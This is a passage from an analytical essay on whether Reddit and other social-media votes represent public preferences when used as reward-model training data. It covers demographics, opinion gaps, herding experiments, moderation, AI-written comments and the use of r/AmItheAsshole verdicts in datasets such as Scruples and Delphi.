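Age has shifted too, though less completely. Adults under 30 now make up about a third of Reddit's adult users, assuming they are still roughly 22% of the population, as they were in 2016. Bender and colleagues' source put their share of users at 64%. EMARKETER's *Reddit has outgrown its young stereotype* also reports Comscore's finding that 62% of Reddit's 124.5 million American visitors in March 2026 were 35 or older. The older figures were already uncertain. Fortune (2016) cited different ones, 70% men and 56% under 30, from a Pew report of the same year. When 4% of adults use a site, a survey of 5,000 people reaches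 only about 200 of its users, so estimates of who they are will vary considerably.

Some other sources still show a larger share of men on Reddit than Pew's latest survey does. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 61% of Reddit users were men. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US citizens held around each presidential election. It found that most Reddit users were still men in 2024, though X had overtaken Reddit as the most male of the big platforms. But *Uncovering the Sociodemographic Fabric of Reddit* (2025) collected about 403,000 accounts whose owners had stated their sex in a post or comment between 2016 and 2020, and only 51% were men. This figure is the least reliable, because people mention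 their sex mostly when it is relevant to the conversation, which is more common in a forum about relationships than in one about graphics cards. Pew's survey is the best guide to American adults as a whole because it starts from a random sample of home addresses.

Among people who regularly got news on Reddit in August 2025, 63% were Democrats or leaned Democratic and 34% were Republicans or leaned Republican (Pew Research Center, 2025). Among regular news users on X, the shares were 42% and 56%. Törnberg finds that Reddit's audience still leaned Democratic in 2024, but less than in 2020.

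### An audience that changes under the same name

Figures on platform use by party go out of date quickly. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X. Gottfried and Park report that by 2025 the order had reversed, with 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats using it. In 2026 the two parties are level again because Republican use has fallen.

Many of those who left Twitter seem to have moved to Bluesky, a newer site built on the same model. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) estimates the political leaning of users who shared at least ten posts during an election cycle. On Twitter, the left-leaning group shrank between 2020 and 2024 and the right-leaning group grew. The combined distribution of Twitter and Bluesky users in 2024 looked much like Twitter's in 2020. Bluesky reached 4% of American adults in 2025, so researchers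 who collect data only from X now miss a small group with very distinct politics, while those who collect only from Bluesky get almost no one outside that group.

Törnberg finds that the share of Americans who use none of the major platforms rose between 2020 and 2024, by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30.

The relevant audience for training data is the one that existed when people voted. OpenAI selected web pages for GPT-2 by Reddit scores up to December 2017, so the older description of Reddit's users as young and male applies to that collection, though it is now out of date. The Stanford pairs stop in 2022, when between 18% and 22% of American adults used Reddit, and their collection started from the highest-scoring posts of all time, some of which are presumably much older. Using the 2026 table to describe either dataset's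 voters would make them look more like the public than they were.

### Outside the United States

Pew and Törnberg cover only the United States. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* reports that more of Reddit's users live in the United States than in any other country, with the United Kingdom and Canada next. If the target population is everyone a chatbot will talk to, this uneven spread across countries is probably a bigger problem than the age and education gaps between American users and the American public.

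In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 datasets in eight languages built to train hate speech detectors. These are not preference data, but they also combine social media posts with people's judgments of them. Twitter was by far the most common source. For English, Arabic and Spanish, the team inferred where the writers lived from the coordinates attached to some posts and the locations in users' profiles.

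Most of the English posts came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Relative to their shares of the world's English speakers, these two countries, Canada and Australia were heavily overrepresented in the datasets, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were heavily underrepresented. Egypt, Algeria and Iraq were also underrepresented in the Arabic datasets, as were Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish ones. For English, the country mix in the datasets had a correlation of 0.99 with the mix on Twitter, although large gaps between the two remained. Even a random sample of English tweets would therefore have been skewed. The exact proportions are uncertain because the team could locate the writers of only 8% of the English posts, and people in some countries may be more likely to share their location.

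Where voters live can directly affect how they judge a comment. A short form of the word "Pakistani" is an ordinary abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. British voters would downvote a comment that Pakistani voters would ignore, and in an English-language dataset the British voters are likely to outnumber them. Tonneau and colleagues also found that no English dataset in their survey documented where both the posts and the people who judged them came from. Around two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets documented both, and the two matched at least partly. Their explanation is that researchers tend to equate English with American English, so they don't consider where posts and judges come from.

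More than two billion people do not use the internet, so no platform records their votes. Hundreds of millions more use other platforms. The Chinese government blocks both Reddit and X, so people in China post and vote on Weibo, Zhihu and other domestic services, and none of the vote datasets discussed so far draws on these. Messaging apps are an even larger gap, because private chats produce no public scores for researchers to collect. This gap also affects data from the United States, where Pew's 2026 survey found that 56% of Hispanic adults use WhatsApp and 19% use Reddit, compared with 24% and 25% of white adults. Votes collected from Reddit therefore include relatively few from Hispanic Americans.

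### How far the opinions differ

As in the examples of answers A and B, these gaps matter only if the groups also disagree. Most studies comparing users' opinions with the public's are about Twitter, because researchers had easy access to its users and data for many years.

For Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), 2,791 American adults who used Twitter answered questions that Pew had also put to the public. The differences were largest on race, immigration and gender:

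| Opinion | Twitter users | All US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Black people are treated less fairly than white people | 64% | 54% |
| Immigrants strengthen the country | 66% | 57% |
| Barriers in society make it harder for women to get ahead | 62% | 56% |
| People take offensive content online too seriously | 59% | 54% |
| "Very attached" to their local community | 12% | 17% |

These gaps run from 5 to 10 points. A majority of the public agreed with a majority of Twitter users on all three political questions, so a reward model trained on either group's choices would rank the two sides in the same order. The model trained on Twitter users' choices would be too confident in the majority's side. Pew describes users' views on other subjects as not dramatically different from everyone else's. The two groups also had similar shares of people who called themselves very liberal, but 14% of Twitter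 users placed themselves at the very conservative end of the scale, compared with 25% of the public.

According to Pew's figures, youth explains little of why Twitter users were more Democratic than the public. Among people who favoured either party, 60% of Twitter users and 52% of all adults were Democrats or leaned that way. Among those aged 18 to 49, the shares were 63% of Twitter users and 55% of the public. Among those aged 50 and over, they were 53% and 47%. About half of all adults were under 50, compared with 73% of Twitter users. If Twitter users had had the public's age mix, 0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 53 = 58% of them would have been Democratic. The surplus of young people therefore accounts for about two of the eight points. The rest comes from political differences between Twitter users and other people their own age, which a check of users' ages cannot reveal.

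Blank and Lutz, in *Representativeness of social media in Great Britain*, compared six platforms and found none representative of the population. Age and social position influenced who belonged to several of them. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* summarises research by the political scientists Jon Mellon and Christopher Prosser. Using the 2015 British Election Study, they found that social media users, especially Twitter users, were further left and more socially liberal than the general population. In that year's election, which the Conservatives won, Twitter users favoured Labour over the Conservatives by 37% to 31%, while non-users favoured the Conservatives by 38% to 31%. By 2017 Labour voters on Twitter outnumbered Conservative ones by two to one, according to the Hansard Society, a British research body that studies Parliament.

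*X and Bluesky users are not representative of the general public* (2025), by the polling company Verian, reports a survey of 5,561 people in the United Kingdom, reached through randomly chosen addresses between November 2024 and January 2025. X's users were much younger than the public, with 46% aged 16 to 34 against 29%, and 60% of them were men. Yet their opinions overall were broadly similar to the public's. For example, 54% of X users said human activity is mainly or entirely responsible for climate change, compared with 50% of the public. Among Bluesky users, 84% said so. Only about 3% of the sample, fewer than 200 people, used Bluesky, but the 34-point gap between them and the public is far too large to be due to chance in a group of that size.

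The opinions of X's users agree with the British public's because two opposite skews happen to cancel. Young people in Britain tend to be more liberal than old people, so an audience this young ought to lean left. Verian concludes that X's users must be more conservative than others of their age. The voting figures fit, since 22% of X users who voted in 2024 chose the right-wing party Reform UK, compared with 14% of all voters. Correcting only the age mix would therefore move the result away from the public's opinion. Any change in who joins or leaves X could also upset the balance, so it is a poor basis for a dataset that someone will use for years.

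### French users, issue by issue

Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure*, give the most detailed comparison by subject. They compared positions on eight political dimensions between 978,050 X accounts that followed members of the French parliament in February 2023 and 1,417 French respondents to the European Social Survey. They inferred each X user's position from the politicians the user followed, used experts' ratings of the parties to fix the scales, and checked the results against political statements in users' profiles.

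The gap between X users and the French public on each issue is the average distance people in one group would have to move along the scale to match the other group's distribution, divided by the greatest distance possible. A gap of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that everyone in one group is at the opposite end of the scale from everyone in the other. The gap was under 0.1 on European integration and on distrust of elites, and under 0.15 on the general left-right scale. These three issues used eleven-point scales, where 0.1 is an average shift of one point. On social liberalism the gap was above 0.4, or more than one and a half points on a five-point scale. The French public was close to a liberal consensus on this issue, while the X users were spread widely.

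Overall, the X users were further right than the public, more hostile to immigration and more opposed to the political establishment. American Twitter users leaned the other way in 2019, so the direction of the bias depends on the country and the year.

I would discount the largest gap somewhat.

The survey question was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and most French people now agree. The scale for X users was based on where experts placed whole parties on social questions, which cover a much broader range of issues. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the difference in measures. Vendeville and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only survey respondents who said they were politically active online, and got similar results. So being politically active online doesn't explain the gaps, which come either from who uses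 X and follows politicians there or from the method.

The team also found that positions on different issues were more strongly correlated among X users than among survey respondents, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.18. An audience can match the public on every individual issue and still contain far fewer people with mixed views, such as someone who wants both less immigration and more redistribution. The method probably exaggerates this difference, because it infers all eight of a user's positions from the same list of followed politicians, which tends to make those positions more correlated.

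### Platforms can change their users' opinions

Changes in users' own views, as well as who joins and who leaves, may create gaps between users and the public. King's College London's *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 Americans, which suggests that people who were already on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022 became modestly more conservative afterwards across a wide range of issues. The change was about the size of the effect that researchers have found for Fox News. If that is right, votes from the same people on the same site can record different preferences a few years apart, partly because of the owner's changes to the site.

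People who rely on social media for political news don't necessarily hold more extreme opinions. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the research organisation NatCen found that 26% of people who get their political news mainly from social media held strongly left-wing or right-wing views, compared with 32% of those who mainly use other media. In the social media group, 47% expressed little or no interest in politics, compared with 30% of the others. People in this group are mostly readers, and those who don't care for politics are unlikely to vote much on political posts.

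### What can be said about Reddit

These opinion comparisons are all about Twitter, X, Bluesky or social media in general, while the vote datasets come mainly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. For Reddit, the surveys cover party and ideology but not opinions on particular issues. In 2016, 47% of people who got news on Reddit called themselves liberal, compared with 24% of all adults.

Party affiliation allows a rough estimate of how far Reddit users' opinions differ from the public's. If Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, and 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans use Reddit, then Democrats make up 62% of the Reddit users who favour a party. On a hypothetical question where 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans agree, 60% of the public would agree, compared with 66% of Reddit users. This six-point error is in the same range as the gaps Pew found on Twitter, but it comes from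 a question that sharply divides the parties, and it would vanish on a question where they agree. The estimate assumes that Reddit's Democrats and Republicans think like others in their party. Twitter's users did not think like others of their age, so the true error could well be larger.

### How good a benchmark surveys are

Each of these studies uses a survey to measure public opinion, but surveys also have a selection problem. Pew Research Center puts many of its questions to a standing panel. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* reports that 87% of the members Pew approached in late May 2026 took part, but the response rate is 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. The figures on who uses Reddit and X come from a separate survey, which had a 30% response rate in 2026 according to SSRS, the company that conducted it.

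A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who respond hold the same opinions as those who don't, but it allows a small difference in willingness to respond to cause a large error. Suppose the public divides equally on a question, and 3.3% of one side agree to take surveys compared with 2.7% of the other, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The survey will show a 55–45 split, an error as large as some of the gaps between Twitter users and the public. At a response rate of 30%, the two sides would have to differ by six points, 33% against 27%, to produce the same error.

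Pew adjusts its results to match the population on traits such as age, race and education. This helps only to the extent that those traits are correlated with the opinion being measured. People who agree to answer surveys for years may be more patient, more trusting or more interested in public affairs than others of the same age and education.

Some of this error cancels out when users and non-users answer the same survey, as they did for Verian and Törnberg, because the ways survey-takers differ from other people affect both groups. It cancels out less reliably when the two groups come from different sources. Pew drew its 2019 Twitter users from a panel run by the polling company Ipsos and included only people willing to share their account names. In the French study, only one of the two groups answered questions.

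Surveys also leave people out by design. Törnberg notes that the election study excludes non-citizens, people in prisons and care homes, soldiers abroad and people without a fixed address, and under-represents people who lack reliable internet access or speak neither English nor Spanish. Pew's figures for Asian Americans describe only those who speak English. The French comparison began with 1,771 respondents and dropped the 354, or one in five, who had skipped or declined at least one question or said they didn't know. A count of votes doesn't represent these people either.

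The surveys can show that a 34-point gap on Bluesky is real, but not whether a gap of three or four points on X is. They also measure opinions on issues, not which of two answers people prefer. To find out directly how far forum votes depart from the public's preferences, researchers would have to show a random sample of adults the pairs of comments the forum voted on and count how often their choices match the forum's.

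## What a vote or a like records

Surveys of a platform's users count everyone who visits. A vote comes only from a visitor who saw the post, reacted to it and chose to click, and it reaches a training set only if the post is still up when a researcher copies the page. Each step removes some people and opinions and gives others more influence.

### A few people write most of the content

People can only vote on what somebody has posted, and most users post very little. According to Price (2019), in *New data from Pew Research on adult users of Twitter*, the most active 10% of American users wrote 80% of the country's tweets. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers 917 public accounts over three months in the summer of 2021. The most active quarter of users produced 97% of the tweets. The median user in that quarter posted 65 times a month, and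 the median among the rest did not post at all. On TikTok, a quarter of adult American users made 98% of the public content, according to Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users are responsible for most* (2024).

Liking takes less effort than writing, so more people do it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,393 American adults in the second half of 2025. In the week before they answered, 26% had publicly posted, shared or commented on news, 45% had liked or saved a post about news, and 56% had discussed or shared news privately. Votes and likes therefore draw on a wider group than text does, but that group is also younger. About a quarter of every age group had posted publicly, whereas liking was more common among young adults.

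It is less clear how the people who post the most differ from other users. In Pew's 2021 study, heavy tweeters resembled light tweeters in most basic traits and attitudes, but 44% of them were under 30, compared with 20% of light tweeters. They were also more likely to use Twitter to express opinions (77% against 29%). Törnberg measured how strongly people feel about politics by the gap between their ratings of Republicans and Democrats, and found that people with the widest gaps posted about politics most often on both Facebook and Twitter. The two findings are compatible if heavy posters mostly hold the same opinions as other users but dislike the opposing party more.

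In 2024, Democratic voters still slightly outnumbered Republican voters among X users, but Republicans had a modest majority when Törnberg weighted users by how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democrats had led by about 45 points on that weighted measure.

Heavy commenters can also be more hostile. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) compared three groups of news commenters: the most active 1%, the next 9%, and the least active 40%. It found that the share of hateful comments rose with activity, and the gap was especially wide in political news.

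Votes are probably concentrated too, though platforms don't publish who casts them. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded everything that 309 Reddit users did on the site for a year. For about half of them, voting made up less than 1% of their activity. The more active people were, the more votes they cast in total. According to Asianet Newsable's *Reddit’s CEO Wants To Build ‘The Most Human Place On The Internet’*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in December 2025 that r/popular, the feed Reddit then showed newcomers, reflected what its most active users liked and gave a false impression of a single Reddit culture.

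### Who keeps quiet

Some people keep an opinion to themselves because they think the rest of the forum disagrees. According to the *spiral of silence* theory, this makes the opinion look rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it fall silent. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, tested the theory on twelve political subreddits. They couldn't find unposted opinions by reading the forums, so they had a language model propose controversial topics for each subreddit. Active members then confirmed which topics were relevant and acceptable there, and the researchers asked members for their opinions and whether they would post them.

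In a study that collected 439 responses, people who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote a post that expressed the minority view, which matters more for preference data. Reddit doesn't show who voted, so fear of exposure can't be the whole explanation.

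On r/politics, 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal, but 74.4% of the links posted there had a liberal slant. If non-liberals were half as likely to post as liberals, liberals would post 58.6 / (58.6 + 20.7), or 74%, of the links. The close match must be partly luck, since many non-liberals may not feel outnumbered enough to post less, and the subreddit accepts only links to approved news outlets, whose slant also affects the total. Still, a difference in posting rates could produce a gap of this size without censorship or an unusual membership.

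These answers describe what people expect to do, which is not always what they do. Until 2024, anyone on X could see which posts a person had liked. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports that people on both the left and the right said they would be more willing to like controversial posts if their likes were private, with larger increases among the better educated and better paid. It also reports that engagement with such posts did not rise after X hid likes. The effect of silence on votes may likewise be smaller than Zhao and colleagues' survey suggests.

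Other people leave altogether. In a survey from the early summer of 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a third of American adults had left an online community at some point. Among those who had left, most had lost interest, 57% mentioned too much arguing, and 43% mentioned harassment. Half of the Republicans and 39% of the Democrats in this group said that politics came up too much.

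### Early votes change later ones

*Herding* is the tendency to vote as earlier voters did because their votes are visible. It is hard to detect by watching a site, because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this problem with a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, between December 2010 and May 2011 the researchers gave 4,049 randomly chosen new comments a false upvote and 1,942 a false downvote, and left 95,290 alone. The site's users then cast 308,515 votes on these comments, about three per comment.

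In an experiment that added false votes to comments, the next voter was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with a false upvote than an untouched one. Comments with a false upvote ended with scores 25% higher on average, while false downvotes made no lasting difference on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed the false downvotes and others corrected them, so the two reactions cancelled out. He adds that the false votes drew more people into voting, but the team found little sign that these people were mainly favourable or mainly hostile. He concludes that some voters changed their judgment.

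Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. From September 2013 to January 2014, they sampled 93,019 new posts and 96,486 new comments. Their program gave roughly a third of each an upvote and another third a downvote. They recorded each score after four days, subtracted their own votes and compared the groups.

| Where the false vote went | Effect of a false upvote on the final score | Effect of a false downvote |
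|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | no lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | no reliable change | −37% |

The two sites differed most in what happened after a false downvote on a comment, probably because they ranked comments differently. Reddit orders comments largely by score, so one early downvote pushes a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can offset the downvote. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time alone.

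Suppose two equally good replies would each have finished with a score of 8. If one receives a stray early upvote, it finishes with 10, at the first experiment's average. If it receives a stray downvote instead, it finishes with 5, at Reddit's average. Either way, the data now contain a preference between two replies that readers liked equally. Stanford's time rule doesn't exclude such pairs. The twofold gap in scores that the researchers recommend would exclude them, since 10 is only 1.25 times 8 and 8 is 1.6 times 5. But these are averages over thousands of comments, and the effect on a single comment can be much bigger.

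Early voters are not a random sample of users. In Glenski and colleagues' logs, users changed the order of posts in only 3% of page loads, and in 68% of those cases they chose to see the newest first, so people deliberately looking at the newest posts accounted for about 2% of page loads. If many early votes come from such people, herding carries the taste of a small group into the final score. Purely random early votes would favour good and bad replies alike, so a reward model trained on enough pairs would learn smaller differences between answers than it should, but it would not learn the wrong preferences.

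Herding on the unnamed site was strongest in politics, culture and society, and business. Forum votes are thus most prone to herding on subjects where people's values differ, and Wang and colleagues found that adding more votes stopped helping on those same subjects.

### Voting without reading

Glenski and colleagues also recorded whether people opened a post before voting on it. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of these they had opened neither the content nor the comments. Nearly a third of the voters opened fewer than 20% of posts before voting on them, and only 17% opened at least 80%. Some Reddit posts are a single sentence or joke that fits in the title, so people can read them without opening them. The participants also volunteered for the study, so they may differ from other users.

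The finding applies to GPT-2 because OpenAI used the scores of Reddit posts to choose the model's training pages. The logs run from August 2015 to July 2016, which is within the period that collection covers. If those participants were typical, many of the votes used to choose the pages were based on headlines.

Votes on comments are better evidence than votes on posts, because the comment's text is on the page next to the voting arrows. The 309 users also cast about four and a half times as many votes on comments as on posts.

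### What people get the chance to vote on

Page order affects which replies people read. In the same logs, users were about four times as likely to click or vote on the top post in a list as on the tenth, and activity fell sharply between the 25th and 26th, where the first page ended. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often attract thousands. Later users may therefore never see a reply that scores poorly at first.

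Moderators can remove whatever breaks a forum's rules, so they limit what readers can vote on. The Stanford researchers chose well-moderated subreddits with policies against harassment and bigotry. One of them, r/AskHistorians, expects answers to cite sources. Its votes can show which sourced answer readers preferred, but not whether they would have preferred a short, unsourced one. A reward model trained on those votes therefore learns readers' preferences only among the answers that moderators allow.

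Moderation may also discourage people from posting. Zhao and colleagues found that members were less willing to share minority views on subreddits that removed posts more strictly, and more willing where they thought the community was diverse. They had expected stricter removal to make people with minority views feel safer, as earlier research had suggested. Both results are correlations, so strict moderation may not have caused the reluctance. Divisive subjects may both require more moderation and make people more afraid to speak.

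A few people used to moderate many of Reddit's large communities at once. Reddit announced that from March 2026 nobody could moderate more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors. If the limit has worked, control over the community rules that shape votes is somewhat less concentrated in recent data than in older datasets.

Reddit is also changing who sees a post. UA.News' *Reddit introduces separate recommendation and subscription feeds* describes two new home pages that Reddit began rolling out worldwide in October 2026. "Following" shows only posts from communities the user has joined. "For You" mixes these with posts from other communities, chosen to suit the user's interests. Reddit already recommended posts from communities users had not joined, so the change may be modest, but Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* suggests it could reshape how people discover communities.

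If more of a baking forum's votes come from people sent there by a recommendation system, the voters will know less about baking and be more like Reddit's users in general. Their votes would then be less useful for questions with right answers, but perhaps more useful for questions of taste. A dataset that spans the autumn of 2026 will mix votes from people who found the forum themselves with votes from people who were sent there, and the scores can't be used to separate them.

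### What people click on and what they say they want

Platforms often choose what to recommend by predicting *engagement*, meaning whether a user will like, share, reply to or linger on a post. This assumes that people want to see more of what they respond to. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that assumption on 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025).

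Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They shuffled the tweets together and asked the participant about each one, including who it criticised, which emotions it expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Both sets were collected for the same user at the same moment, so the comparison separates the algorithm's choices from the user's choice of accounts to follow.

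The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the algorithm's feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the newest-first feed. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

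Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general and a poor one in politics, although Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered preferences are therefore not necessarily fairer than their clicks. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so civil tweets from opponents may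 have been scarce.

The audit is limited as evidence about preference data because Twitter's ranking combined ten kinds of engagement, some as passive as keeping a tweet on screen for two minutes. An upvote is a deliberate act of approval and may be closer to a considered judgment. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It is safer to conclude that users can like only what the feed has shown them, and that this feed showed them more angry tweets than they said they wanted.

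An experiment suggests that platforms could reduce this distortion without annoying people. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of three feeds, with about 20 million posts and weekly surveys of participants. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one moved posts by the most prolific posters down and made toxic posts less likely to appear. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

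### Comments that no person wrote

Language models write some of the comments that people vote on. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had covertly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months to test whether AI could change people's minds. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Members replied to the comments and voted on them, believing that real people had written them.

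A preference pair built from those comments would contain the text and the score but no record of the deception. Readers may have upvoted a comment because it seemed to be a survivor's account of her own life. A reward model would attribute the score to the wording and learn to reward invented personal experience. The Stanford pairs also draw on r/changemyview, but their data ends before the experiment began.

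La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for undisclosed AI text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They examined about 9 million comments of at least 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) and counted a comment as machine-written only if their detector was at least 99% confident. The share was small overall, but it reached 6.3% on r/askscience and 7.7% on r/malefashionadvice in July 2023, and 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023. The Stanford dataset includes r/askscience, and Anthropic's includes r/malefashionadvice. Discussion forums had the lowest shares, peaking at 1.3%. The true figures are probably higher because the threshold was strict.

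For each forum and month, they also compared the scores of machine-written comments with those of a thousand random samples of human comments. The machine-written comments scored about as well, and in a few cases better, so voters were not filtering them out.

More recently, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 Reddit comments from 149 communities. After ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments did not build up faster in communities where people seek information than in the others. One detector suggested a relative fall of 5.7%, but it could reliably recognise machine-written comments only from GPT-4o. A comparison between communities also can't reveal a rise that happened in all of them.

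*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimates are based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 2019 to 2026 and are corrected for detector errors. Among the most widely linked sites, which include platforms such as Vimeo and Yahoo, the share was 11.6%. That figure may be closer to the share on a site like Reddit, although it counts pages, not comments.

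Even a modest share of machine-written replies affects many preference pairs, because each pair contains two replies. If 12% of a forum's replies were machine-written and replies were paired at random, about 23% of pairs (1 − 0.88²) would include at least one machine-written reply.

Automated accounts can both write and vote. Glenski and Weninger's program cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit. They were certain that the site counted all of them, because they checked regularly that it had not blocked their accounts. Reddit's defences may have improved since 2014, but researchers can't tell from a score alone whether the votes came from people.

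### Learning from an earlier model's text

AI-written comments make preference data partly circular. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to write in a warm, encouraging style because annotators liked it. People paste its answers into a forum, where readers upvote some of them. Another developer then trains a reward model on the votes. When a pasted answer gets more votes than the comment it is paired with, the reward model learns to score the first chatbot's style highly. The next chatbot learns that style from the reward model, and people post its answers to the forum too.

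The votes at each stage may be sincere, but the range of replies people can choose between changes. If most replies to a question share one chatbot's style, the votes can only rank versions of that style and can't show whether readers would have preferred something else. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on Reddit expressed more warmth and gave more praise and recognition than human ones, in the manner of AI assistants.

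Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with votes they held back from training. This test would not reveal the problem, because agreement can rise just from the training votes and the held-back votes concerning text from the same few models. The reward model would appear to predict human preferences better even though the data contained less information about them.

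Visokay and colleagues make the same point about text, writing that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by using Reddit votes from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But Reddit then had fewer users, and a larger share of them were men.

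## Reddit's moral verdicts as a stand-in for human judgment

In 2013, the photographer Marc Beaulac started r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit whose members judge each other's conduct, because he wanted to know whether he had been wrong in an argument with female colleagues about their office's temperature. It now has more than 24 million members. AI researchers have used its verdicts both as training examples of moral judgment and as the correct answers in tests of chatbots. Both uses assume that the forum judges roughly as other people would.

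### How the forum reaches a verdict

Users judge a poster by replying with a label and their reasons, and only replies made directly to the post count.

| Label | Meaning | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | The poster is not at fault | 57% |
| YTA | The poster is at fault | 30% |
| NAH | Nobody is at fault | 7% |
| ESH | Everybody is at fault | 6% |

The shares come from the counts in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021), which covers 1.26 million labelled comments on 7,500 posts from January 2017 to August 2019. A fifth label, INFO, asks the poster for more detail. Researchers usually merge NTA with NAH and YTA with ESH, so a commenter who blames everyone counts as blaming the poster.

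The label on the comment with the most votes becomes the final verdict, according to the main text of *Morality in The Mundane* (2022), Botzer and colleagues, and WHYY's *What’s fueling the rise of AITA*. People often describe the verdict as a majority vote instead, as *Morality in The Mundane* does in the caption to its example. If 60 commenters blame a poster and 40 clear her, the official verdict still clears her when a witty comment from one of the 40 gets the most upvotes.

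Timing matters a lot under this rule. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the bot that labels each post after 18 hours, the top comments between November 2022 and early April 2023 appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. Such comments have almost all 18 hours to gain votes from herding. The people who write them also earn a point towards a public rank, which gives people a reason to reply quickly and write what they expect the crowd to like.

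In those five months the forum cleared 72% of posters, blamed 16%, and decided in another 5% of cases that nobody was at fault. A model that cleared every poster without reading the post would have matched about 77% of the verdicts, so a high rate of agreement with the forum can mean very little.

Researchers also measure the crowd's opinion in different ways. When Botzer and colleagues extended their analysis to ten other subreddits, they took the top-voted comment as the community's judgment. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) counted the comments on each side and ignored the votes, partly because votes tend to go to comments that agree with the official verdict. The two methods would give opposite verdicts on the poster in the example above.

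### Scruples, Delphi and the argument over averages

The best-known dataset made from the forum is Scruples, which Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi published in 2021. It contains about 625,000 judgments on 32,000 posts. They recorded how many commenters took each side of a conflict, and found that many conflicts divided people.

Each post has about 20 judgments on average, which is few for a close case. If 55% of potential commenters would blame a poster and 20 of them reply independently, there is a 25% chance that most of the 20 will clear the poster. A label that records only the majority verdict would then be wrong even about the forum's own members.

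Scruples became one of five sources of training data for Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released later in 2021. A user typed a short description of an action, and Delphi returned a brief judgment. It approved of helping a friend, for example, but not of helping a friend spread fake news. Many of its roughly 1.7 million training examples were judgments by paid crowd workers, some about situations taken from Reddit, so Delphi learned from both forum members and crowd workers.

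Delphi was trained on what particular people thought about particular situations, and it presented the average of their opinions as a moral ruling. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that an average of opinions only describes what people think and has no moral authority. For example, a model trained the same way on the opinions of white voters in the American South in 1850 would have approved of slavery, and more data from the same people would have made it more confident.

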